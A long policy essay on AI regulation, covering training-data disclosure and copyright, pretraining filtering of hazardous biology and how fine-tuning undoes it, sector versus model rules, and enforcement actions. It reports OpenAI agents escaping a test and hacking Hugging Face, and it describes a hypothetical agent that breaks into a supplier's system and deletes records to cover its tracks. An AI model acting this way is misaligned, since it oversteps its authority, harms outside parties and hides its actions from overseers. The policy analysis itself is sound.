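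xAI sued to overturn AB 2013 on 29 December 2025, three days before it took effect. The company argues that the law forces it to give up trade secrets and compels it to speak. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a campaign group's page on the case, objects that xAI is claiming secrecy over material it obtained from other people. That objection is only partly convincing, since a company's choice and mixture of sources can be valuable even if every source is public. But a high-level summary need not reveal the exact mixture.

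In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He criticised xAI's reliance on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). As the law firm Jones Walker points out, he held only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, not that the law is constitutional. xAI appealed. According to Atkins's *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (2026), the appeal judges seemed sceptical of xAI's case at a hearing on 18 November and cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. They had not published a decision by 28 November.

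Neither summary would help much with biological or cyber risk, because a developer can complete both without stating how much pathogen research its data contained or whether it removed any. Voluntary accounts often lack detail too. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes automated filters for sexual content and sensitive personal data, but it gives no quantities for them and leaves tailored detection of individual harms to future work.

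### Copyright and the EU opt-out

The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for computer analysis, unless the copyright holder has opted out. For material online, the opt-out normally has to be in a form that software can read. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for finding and respecting these opt-outs. Companies that sign the copyright chapter of the EU's Code of Practice promise to obey robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner lists the pages that automated crawlers should avoid. They also promise not to bypass paywalls or crawl known piracy sites.

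An opt-out requires authors to object themselves. It works poorly for copies on websites they don't control, and opting out later can't remove a book from a model already trained on it.

American law has no equivalent opt-out. Developers rely on fair use, a doctrine that permits some copying without permission, depending partly on how far the new use differs from the original and whether it harms the market for the work. Three district court rulings from 2025 show how much the facts matter:

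- In February, Judge Stephanos Bibas ruled against Ross Intelligence, which had used Thomson Reuters' legal summaries to build a competing search tool. The tool did not use generative AI.
- In June, Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, and so was scanning print copies it had bought. Keeping millions of pirated books in a permanent library was not.
- Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had offered too little evidence of harm to their market. He added that training without permission would often be illegal, since a model can flood the market with competing works.

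Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to settle the claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of nearly 500,000 works. The company had largely won the dispute over training, and the settlement was for how it had obtained its copies. Music companies have instead used lawsuits to obtain licensing deals. In late 2025, Universal settled with the music generator Udio, and Warner settled with Udio's rival Suno, in deals that allowed licensed products.

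These outcomes give developers good reason to buy their data but do little to make a model less dangerous. The settlement required Anthropic to destroy the pirated files, but not any trained models. Paying a publisher to license a virology textbook does not remove the virology from a model trained on it.

European courts have also considered whether a model itself contains copies of the works it was trained on. In November 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained the lyrics of nine songs because they could reproduce them, and that the copyright exception for computer analysis did not cover this. A week earlier, the High Court in London found that Stability AI's image generator did not store Getty Images' photographs. If the Munich view prevails, an author could object to the distribution of a model as well as to the copying done to train it.

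### Personal data

Data protection law raises a similar question, because a model trained on web pages may repeat facts about the people who appear in them. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, issued an opinion concluding that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. To count as anonymous, the model must have only an insignificant likelihood of revealing personal data from its training, whether through deliberate extraction or ordinary questions.

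A developer can train on personal data without consent, on the basis of "legitimate interests", if it has a lawful purpose, needs the data to achieve it, and finds that the rights of the people concerned do not outweigh that purpose. The developer must take into account what those people would reasonably expect, and giving them an easy way to object helps its case. In May 2025 a court in Cologne allowed Meta to use this basis to train on public posts by adult users.

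The main difficulty is removing personal data after a model has been trained on it. Training spreads what the model learns over billions of parameters, so a company cannot delete one person's data as it would delete a row from a database. The board's opinion allows regulators to order the erasure of an unlawfully trained model, and in 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo app Everalbum delete face-recognition software trained on its users' pictures. Deleting a general-purpose model would be a very severe response to one person's complaint, so developers have tended to block particular outputs and leave the information in the model.

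### Removing hazardous knowledge before training

The same difficulty affects efforts to make a model forget dangerous science. Developers can train a finished model to refuse questions about a subject, or use "unlearning" methods that try to erase it. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it, and *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer consistently undid earlier protections. O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether a model would be harder to tamper with in this way if it had never learned the material.

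The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, one on unfiltered data and the others on filtered versions. To build the filter, they used another AI model to extract key terms from 24,453 scientific documents related to biological threats, then searched the training data for those terms. Over 90% of the training documents contained fewer than two of the terms and were kept. In the two-stage version, a small classifier screened the rest to determine which to remove, so that a news article that mentioned pathogens in passing could stay. This two-stage filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document flagged by the search, between 8% and 9% of the total.

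On the standard multiple-choice test of this subject, always choosing the longest answer gives a score of 46%, against 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model scored each possible answer separately, without being shown the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and they showed no apparent loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

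O'Brien and colleagues then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on text about biological threats. The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as the best protections added after training could withstand. They also withstood fine-tuning on harmless text, which quickly weakened the other protections.

These results are impressive compared with earlier methods, but 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the number the models were trained on. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that a fine-tuning run of that length costs less than $100 if suitable data is available. The data may cost more. Other researchers spent over $200,000 creating the documents and tests that O'Brien and colleagues used, and truly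 dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble.

The models were also small. By the usual estimate, each took about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP to train, while Llama 3.1 405B took over 1,600 times as much. The test measured factual knowledge related to biological weapons, not whether a model could help someone make them.

### What the 2026 experiments add

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) examined how the effects of filtering change with scale. The study used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. The best method hid individual medical words and phrases instead of deleting whole documents, so the model could still learn from the rest of the page. The largest model trained this way predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000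 of the compute. When whole documents were removed, the equivalent unfiltered model used about 1/30 of the compute. Both effects grew with model size, which is encouraging for the use of filtering on frontier models, although these were far larger than any model in the experiment.

After the same refusal training, models trained with Rathi and Radford's best filtering method refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model. Some researchers had worried that a model ignorant of a subject couldn't learn to refuse questions about it, but these models only had to tell unfamiliar subjects from familiar ones. They were worse at telling one medical field from another, so a developer could not easily use this method to allow some medical questions and refuse others.

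*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined filtering with training that pushes the model away from the unwanted subject. For a billion-parameter model, an attacker then needed over 20 times as much medical text to restore the lost knowledge as after filtering alone. Developers would still have to find out whether this works at frontier scale, and 20 times a very small amount of text may not be much of an obstacle.

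The least encouraging result comes from protein models, which learn from amino acid sequences instead of ordinary text. Maiwald and colleagues found that leaving viral proteins out of the training data made these models worse at tasks involving viruses while largely preserving their other abilities, and the effect grew with model size. But fine-tuning on the missing data restored almost all of the lost performance for under $80 of computing, even for the largest model. The cost rose with model size, so it could become a serious obstacle for much bigger models. The tests measured predictions about viral proteins and did not test the ability to cause harm.

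Filtering also discards useful knowledge, since a vaccine researcher may need the virology that a developer removes. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) explores confining knowledge of a subject to particular parts of the network. Developers could then give trusted users the complete model and everyone else a version without those parts. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) takes a related approach and notes that filtering depends on accurate labels, which are difficult to obtain for huge datasets. Localising the knowledge can still work when developers have identified only about half the harmful examples. For an open-weight release, though, the developer would have to withhold the sensitive parts permanently, because it could not control who gets them after release.

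No major Western law yet requires developers to filter hazardous science out of training data. The EU's Code of Practice lists filtering as one example of a safety measure and leaves the choice to the company. China has stricter rules for political and other prohibited content. Under a 2024 technical standard, providers of generative AI services should not use a source if more than 5% of it is illegal or harmful information. A government with the power to keep weapons research out of models could also keep out criticism of itself, so a filtering law would need to define narrowly what developers must remove.

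### Restricting access to biological data

If suitable data is the main thing an attacker lacks, governments could make filtering more durable by controlling that data. Maiwald and colleagues found evidence for this, as their models became proficient with a family of viruses mostly by training on data on that family and did not readily generalize from others. Withholding data on a few dangerous families might therefore limit what a model can do with them while leaving most biological data open.

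In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026), Bloomfield and colleagues proposed sorting pathogen data into five levels by how much it would add to a model's dangerous abilities, with stricter controls at each higher level. Most biological data would stay freely available. At the upper levels, researchers would have to show who they are and why they need the data. Scientists already accept similar checks for many human genetic datasets, to protect patients' privacy.

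AI researchers have begun to take comparable precautions. People must apply for access to the document collection used in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, and O'Brien and colleagues decided not to release the filtered pretraining data.

These controls are limited because most of the relevant protein data is already public, as Maiwald and colleagues note. A government can't recall sequences that laboratories around the world have downloaded. Controls make more sense for new experimental results, especially measurements of how particular changes affect a virus, which are expensive to produce and which only one laboratory holds at first. But delays in sharing data during an outbreak could slow work on tests and vaccines. An exemption for emergencies would help, but somebody would have to decide quickly when it applied.

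### Knowledge that arrives after training

A model can use a fact it hasn't memorised. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models questions about biological threats and a scientific abstract containing the answer, and the models did well. An AI agent that can search the web could find such an abstract on its own. "Circuit breaking", a method that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text, prevented the models from using the abstracts. But no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information.

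O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can search for the material may gain little from having a model find it. That is reasonable when the answer is a sentence in an abstract, but less reassuring when the hard part is combining many papers or diagnosing a failed experiment, because a strong general model could help with documents it had never seen before. If the model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer could use this weakness to help trusted scientists, by connecting them to a restricted library while everyone else gets only the filtered model.

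Filtering also works better for knowledge than for behaviour. Removing toxic text does not reliably produce a polite model, and O'Brien and colleagues found that models filtered this way remained open to attack. They suggest that a model learns a scientific fact from a few documents, but can develop a tendency to insult people or comply with harmful requests from much more ordinary material. Bengio and colleagues similarly conclude that filtering seems more effective for broad fields of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

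### Synthetic data, reinforcement learning and code

Rules on sources assume that what a model has learned can be traced back to a document, which is harder with synthetic data. If a developer trains a model on explanations written by an older one, the new model may learn from thousands of books that its developer never copied. The EU form has developers name the models that produced their synthetic data, so a reader could trace the data back one step. However, the older model's summary may only list web domains, and a company that trained that model only for internal use may not have published a summary at all. A filter can still check synthetic text for dangerous subjects, because it works on the content and doesn't require the source.

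Reinforcement learning is harder to cover with data rules because the model may discover, by trial and error, a method that appears in none of its training documents. Neither a copyright licence nor a list of sources would account for that method. A regulator could ask developers to disclose the tasks they train on. Exercises in breaking into computers would be an obvious warning, but ordinary programming exercises can teach many of the same skills without raising concern.

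Cyber risk is the hardest case for data rules because a model trained without instructions for known attacks can still use general programming skill to find new flaws. Meta reported that code made up about 17% of the text used to train Llama 3, and mathematics and reasoning made up another 25%. Removing all of this material would make the model much less useful, including to people who repair software.

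Removing a large share of the training data may also hurt performance more as models grow. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) tested filters that remove poor-quality text, not dangerous text, and kept between 13% and about 50% of the data. Models trained on all the data eventually overtook those trained on any of the filtered sets, and larger models did so earlier. The *Deep Ignorance* filter removed less than a tenth of its data, all of it near one subject, and general tests showed no damage. A similarly small, narrow cut would not remove a model's hacking skill without also harming its ability to program.

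## Sector rules, existing law and voluntary commitments instead of model rules

Many abilities, such as programming, can be used for good or bad purposes. Opponents of special rules for large models therefore argue that governments should regulate how people use AI rather than the models themselves. Drug regulators, bank supervisors and courts already deal with harmful products, and hacking is already a crime. Opponents also argue that new duties for developers would slow useful work and favour the companies rich enough to comply.

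### The argument that harm depends on use

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the fullest case for this position in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity did, and think society can manage its dangers with familiar tools.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends emails that trick a company's employees into giving away passwords. The attacker gathers personal details from social media, asks a model to write a persuasive email, and later uses the stolen passwords. No single request to the model is malicious, and a criminal's request can look the same as a marketing department's because only the attacker's own software contains the whole plan. Training a model to refuse all such requests would mostly block legitimate marketing. They would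 rely on email filters, browser warnings and staff training, which work whether a person or a model wrote the email. For biological weapons, they would restrict dangerous materials and screen the orders that a weapon-maker has to place.

Narayanan and Kapoor also object to policies that try to keep powerful AI in few hands, such as licences for developers or bans on open-weight models. They argue that criminals can ignore a licensing rule and that falling training costs make it harder to enforce. Licensing would also leave more products dependent on a few models, a danger they compare to the computer worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Bommasani and colleagues saw that dependence as a possible reason to regulate widely used models.

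Narayanan and Kapoor prefer "resilience", society's capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. They support measures including transparency requirements for developers, incident reports and whistleblower protection. They would therefore have few objections to much of California's SB 53. They object to governments deciding who may build or release a model.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), a second essay by Kapoor and Narayanan, applies the argument to cyberattacks. Programmers have long had free tools called fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to find the ones that break it. Fuzzers search at a scale no human can match, yet defenders adopted them and software became safer. Kapoor and Narayanan expect a rougher transition this time for schools, hospitals and power grids. But they estimate that open-weight models trail the best closed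 ones by only a few months, so restricting a release would give defenders little extra time.

A few months could still matter if defenders used them to repair their systems. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this, which is why they are fairly relaxed about voluntary testing before release. They also admit that governments have neglected resilience, because it needs money, legislation and cooperation between many agencies, while a president can act alone to restrict a company. Resilience may be the better policy in principle, but governments may not build it in time.

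Another weakness is the assumption that accidents mostly hurt whoever adopts a careless system. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test and attacked another company, Hugging Face. There was no customer whose use a regulator could have controlled. Narayanan and Kapoor would point out that better defences at Hugging Face might have helped. Better containment at OpenAI would also have helped.

The critic Zvi argues in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that once a developer has built an unsafe system, nobody can enforce limits on the system or on how people use it. By contrast, *AI Is Not Normal Technology* rejects the premise that AI is a normal technology but accepts that the policy conclusions drawn from it may be right, because a country facing hostile states with powerful AI can't risk slowing its own defences.

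### Why Newsom vetoed SB 1047

SB 1047 would have covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10^26 operations, as well as modified versions of them if someone had spent at least $10 million on the modification. The bill would have required outside audits and a kill switch, and, according to CalMatters, it would have clarified developers' legal liability.

Newsom's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) argued that a law aimed only at the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so. The bill's standards also did not depend on whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, so a large model would have faced strict standards even for basic tasks.

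These objections call for opposite changes to the law. If small models can be as dangerous as large ones, a law limited to large models covers too little, while the complaint about basic tasks is that it covers too much. Both would be fair criticisms of a law meant to deal with AI in general, but SB 1047 was aimed at catastrophes such as attacks on the power grid. For those, whether a model could help with an attack matters more than whether it spends most of its time summarising emails.

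Newsom still supported some AI regulation. He wrote in the veto message that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and that a state law might be justified if Congress did nothing. He had signed over a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the previous 30 days. He later signed SB 53, which used the same compute threshold as the vetoed bill, and by September 2026 he was asking for several of the measures he had vetoed.

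### An AI medical device under a sector regulator

In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first medical device to use AI to make a diagnosis without a doctor reading the image. It screens for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness.

IDx, the manufacturer, began by specifying that the product was for adults with diabetes who had no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and that the photographs had to be taken with a particular camera. Staff in an ordinary clinic take the photographs, and the software recommends either a visit to an eye specialist or another test in 12 months. The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Most new devices get clearance by showing that they are equivalent to one already on sale. Nothing comparable existed, so IDx used a route for novel devices of low to moderate risk.

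IDx then had to show that the product worked. Its trial enrolled 900 patients at ten primary care sites and compared the software's answers with expert readings of more detailed images. Among the 819 patients with complete results, the software detected 87% of those with the disease and cleared 91% of those without it. The targets, set in advance, were 85% and 82.5%. In a clinic that tests 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the disease, those rates mean about 13 missed cases and 84 unnecessary referrals. A medical regulator can judge whether those error rates are acceptable, because it knows how much harm a missed case does and how many patients would otherwise go untested.

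Oversight continues after authorisation, and no stage of the process requires measuring training compute. The manufacturer must report serious injuries and certain malfunctions, and a significant change to the software can require a new review. A 2022 law lets manufacturers get advance approval for a plan of future changes, so they can update an AI product within agreed limits without another review.

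This works because IDx-DR does one job and experts can check its answers. A general chatbot does thousands of jobs, and the FDA's authority depends largely on what the maker says a product is for. A chatbot sold as a general assistant does not necessarily become a medical device when people ask it about their eyesight. A company that builds a diagnostic product on the same model has to satisfy the FDA, though it may know little about the model's training data and have no control over updates. Sector regulation therefore works better when model developers have to give information to the companies that build on their models, as Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires.

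### The EU's high-risk categories

The AI Act regulates uses of AI as well as models. AI counts as high-risk if it is a product, or the safety component of a product, that already needs an outside check under EU product law, as many medical devices, machines and toys do. It also counts as high-risk if it performs a task listed in Annex III, such as ranking job applicants, marking exams, assessing credit or assisting the police.

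The provider of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks, check the quality of its data, keep technical records and logs, and design the system so that people can oversee it. The system must also meet standards of accuracy and security. Organisations that use the system have lighter duties, such as assigning competent staff to supervise it.

Narayanan and Kapoor criticise categories like these because tasks within one field can differ from each other more than the fields do. An insurer might use AI to reject claims or merely to turn scanned forms into text. The Act partly deals with this by exempting Annex III systems that perform narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, unless they profile people. But each company must work out whether its systems qualify, which adds to the legal work that critics complain about.

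None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The AI Omnibus amendments, which took effect on 27 July 2026, moved the start date for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028. The Commission had proposed a delay partly because the technical standards for compliance were late. In the meantime, a system like IDx-DR would still need approval under EU medical device law, so the delay leaves a much smaller gap for medical devices than for recruitment systems, which need no equivalent approval.

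The EU's experience suggests that rules on use are not simpler than rules on models. Its duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, while those for high-risk uses will start over two years later. Regulators can write one set of duties for a few dozen models more easily than they can write standards for every employer, school and bank.

### The UK's reliance on existing regulators

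The UK chose not to create an AI regulator or a general AI law. A 2023 government white paper set out five principles: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and a way to contest decisions. Existing regulators apply these in their own fields. For instance, the medicines regulator deals with diagnostic software and the Financial Conduct Authority deals with lending. The principles have no legal force, so each regulator can act only under powers it already has.

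Sector regulators can adapt their guidance without waiting for Parliament, and a bank deals with supervisors who understand lending. But the regulators differ in their powers and technical staff, and none of them is responsible for frontier models as such. The government's AI Security Institute tests many of those models before release, but it relies on the developers' cooperation and cannot stop a release.

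The Labour government said in 2024 that it would legislate for the most powerful models, but its AI update of 7 September 2026 listed no such bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator, in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*.

### Existing law against developers

American authorities have also begun to use general laws against AI developers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices in most industries. It opened an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies in summer 2026 and confirmed the investigation on 30 September, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*.

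Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the agency has demanded documents about security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing material. The marketing material is relevant because a company that promises strict controls and doesn't apply them may have deceived its customers. Keith (2026) notes in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that when the investigation became public, the FTC had not said whether it had found any violation.

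California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, Bonta claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about the safety of its testing and by letting agents into other organisations' systems without permission. He also claims that OpenAI's unsafe testing is a public nuisance, a legal category for conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people.

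The suit is good evidence for the view that existing law can reach AI developers. Bonta did not need a compute threshold or a new agency, and the case concerns how OpenAI tested its models, before anyone had bought them. His investigation also uncovered information about incidents in which OpenAI lost control of agents. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the complaint states that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 such incidents but told investigators about more than 80. Not all of them were successful attacks.

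OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem "identified by every major AI lab", according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the claims, and it is far from certain that a judge will treat a company's internal testing as a public nuisance.

The penalties may not deter much. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI companies, the total would be $400,000, less than the $1 million maximum for a single violation of SB 53. A court could count violations differently and reach a much larger sum. The state also wants the court to order OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and to change how it works, and either order could matter far more than the penalties.

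At least eight states had already sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT hurt children and gave dangerous medical advice, and British Columbia sued after a school shooting, alleging that the company failed to report the attacker's violent activity on ChatGPT (AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026)). The EU has revised its product liability law to cover software, including AI, for products sold after 9 December 2026. A person injured by a defective AI product will not have to prove that the maker was careless.

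Liability deters a company only if it expects victims to trace the harm to it and expects to be able to pay the damages. If a criminal empties someone's bank account using a scam message written by a model, the victim may never learn which model it was. No developer could compensate the victims of a pandemic, so the threat of damages can't make developers fully account for that risk. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that liability has limits, because causes are often uncertain and the fear of lawsuits can discourage useful work.

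### Promises by the companies

Most leading developers have published safety frameworks, which began as voluntary documents. A typical framework requires extra safeguards when a model reaches particular levels of dangerous ability. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such frameworks. A developer knows its models better than any regulator does and can revise its tests within weeks.

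A company can also revise its promises. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The change is understandable, because a company that pauses alone may let a less careful rival take the lead. But the original pledge would have mattered most when pausing put Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage.

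SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish and can penalize them for secretly breaking a commitment. But they can drop a commitment without penalty if they publish the revised framework and their reasons within 30 days.

Public promises became more formal on 29 September 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its commitments as voluntary. They have four layers:

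- technical controls and monitoring during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent board committee that receives both sets of findings and makes sure the company fixes the problems

The accord asks companies to ensure that their models don't break into other systems. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or set a testing method, and that the companies will meet to develop the standards themselves. When asked whether the accord was binding, Trump said it was "morally" binding, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). It might still have some legal effect through the FTC, because a company that falsely told customers it was complying could face a deception claim.

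### The federal testing scheme

The Trump administration has generally opposed regulation of AI models, but in June 2026 it set up a voluntary system for testing them. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

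The threshold therefore depends on tested ability, not on compute, revenue or sector. The order also rules out using this part to create a compulsory licence. Its other sections contain some of the resilience measures that Kapoor and Narayanan wanted, including a clearinghouse to coordinate repairs to software flaws and better access to defensive tools for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

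The scheme may not be voluntary in practice. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* suggests that participation may become an industry norm. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* claims that within a few weeks the government had used the system to shape how two of the most powerful models were released. A company that saw Anthropic's forced suspension that June may find it hard to refuse a request for early access. Such pressure can make a voluntary scheme more effective, but it also gives officials influence that no legislature defined and that companies have little chance to challenge.

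### What the rules cost

The most detailed estimates of compliance costs come from the EU and concern high-risk uses. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act put the cost of meeting the requirements at €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000. Checking compliance could add €3,000 to €7,500. Together, these costs equal 5% to 9% of the system's price. Users would spend another €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight.

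The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, published a much larger estimate later that year. It calculated that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years, and that a small company with one high-risk system could pay up to €400,000. Most of the €400,000 was for a quality management system, which is a set of internal procedures. The Commission's background study had estimated that this would cost €193,000 to €330,000 for a company starting from nothing.

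Researchers who had worked on that study replied that the €31 billion total came from applying the extra costs to all AI spending, although the Commission expected only 5% to 15% of AI systems to be high-risk. Many companies in fields such as medical devices also have quality systems in place. The reply is convincing about the total, but it doesn't reduce the costs for a start-up that has to build its procedures from scratch.

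These figures undercut the claim that rules for models cost more than sector rules. California's heavier duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. If a company at that level hired 20 people at $400,000 each to comply, it would spend $8 million, or 1.6% of its revenue. This is only an illustration, but the duties would have to be many times more demanding to threaten such a company. SB 1047 would also have exempted most smaller start-ups, as its author Scott Wiener stressed (West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024)). By contrast, a rule on hiring software applies to every supplier of it, including the small ones.

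Delay may be a greater burden than paperwork. A 30-day wait before release matters to a developer whose rivals might launch first, and even more to a hospital waiting for a tool that finds flaws in its network. Industry lobbied over the length of the wait. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, calls the order's reduction of the review period from 90 days to 30 a "minor win" for technology companies.

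### Who captures the regulator

Regulatory capture happens when an agency starts to serve the industry it oversees. Critics of model rules fear that the largest developers will help write the rules and use them to keep out competitors. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* argues that debates on AI policy too often confuse national security with the protection of established companies.

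The theory that large AI companies use regulation against competitors doesn't fit the fight over SB 1047 well, because several of the largest developers fiercely opposed the bill. Another prominent opponent was Fei-Fei Li, an AI researcher whose own start-up had raised $230 million, according to Fortune (2024). But a large company might oppose a strict state law and support a mild federal one that replaces it, so opposition to one bill doesn't disprove the theory. The risk that regulation will keep out competitors is greatest with licences, since a new company would need permission to enter the market. A duty that applies only to companies with large revenues doesn't create that barrier.

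Sector regulators can also be captured by the companies they oversee. The US aviation regulator let Boeing's employees do much of the safety certification work on the 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019. Regulators often gain deep knowledge of an industry through close contact with it, which is also how capture happens. The White House Accord has no regulator to capture, because the companies write the standards themselves.

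### Whether states may act

The technology industry argues that federal law should preempt state AI laws because they form a confusing patchwork. State legislatures considered about 700 AI bills in 2024, by Narayanan and Kapoor's count, and passed dozens.

Congress has so far refused to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing them from a budget bill. When supporters tried to add preemption to the annual defence act that November, 36 attorneys general from both parties objected, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*. They wanted to keep the power to deal with scams and with chatbots that harm children while Congress worked on a law.

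Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 discouraging state regulation, and the Justice Department formed a task force to challenge state laws in court. Wiener called it "absurd" to block the states while doing nothing at the federal level, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

The objection that state laws create a patchwork of conflicting rules is weaker for laws on frontier models than for laws on how AI is used. California and New York use the same compute threshold and revenue test for frontier developers, and a developer facing different incident-reporting deadlines can meet the shorter one everywhere. But an employer operating in 20 states could face 20 different definitions of a discriminatory hiring tool.

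The law firm Pillsbury reports that the Justice Department has intervened in xAI's case against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. The law regulates how AI systems affect people in areas such as employment and lending, which is the approach opponents of model rules usually recommend. Someone who wants to regulate uses instead of models should therefore support laws like this or propose better ones. The administration has opposed state laws on both models and uses without offering a federal replacement for either.

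### An agent that belongs to no sector

Suppose a shop owner asks a general-purpose agent to find cheaper suppliers. The agent guesses the password to a wholesaler's computer system, copies its prices and deletes some records to hide the intrusion. The agent isn't a medical device or a financial product, and nobody told it to break in.

| Who might act | Legal basis | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
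| Sector regulator | Rules for products in its field | Software for finding suppliers has no special regulator |
| FTC | Ban on unfair or deceptive practices | It would have to show an injury to consumers or a misleading claim |
| Federal prosecutors | Computer crime law | The main offences require intent, and neither the owner nor the developer intended a break-in |
| State attorney general | Unfair competition or public nuisance | The California case is only beginning |
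| The wholesaler | A claim for negligence | It must show whether the owner, the app's maker or the model's developer was at fault |
| EU AI Office | AI Act | One break-in may be too small to count as a systemic risk |

Several bodies could act, but none has a clear duty to. The June executive order told the attorney general to prioritise cases against anyone who uses AI to break into computers, which is better suited to deliberate crimes than to a shop owner's careless use of an agent. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, started work on voluntary standards for agents in early 2026. Digital Watch's *Agentic AI in Focus Opportunities Risks and Governance* (2026) reports that the centre planned to gather views sector by sector.

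The EU comes closest to an answer. According to the National Law Review, the Omnibus gave the EU's AI Office exclusive supervision of certain AI systems built on general-purpose models, with powers to inspect companies and impose repeated fines of up to 5% of average daily turnover. If the agent is one of these systems, at least one office is clearly responsible for it. That office could investigate a pattern of small break-ins that no national regulator would notice, even if the agent's ordinary work isn't high-risk.

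A country that prefers sector regulation could do something similar by naming a default regulator for harm that falls outside every field. That regulator would need the agent's logs to find out what happened, and a way to prevent a repeat. In most cases only the model's developer and the company running the agent could provide either, so the regulator would need some authority over them. Even a system that regulates uses would then include a few rules for developers.

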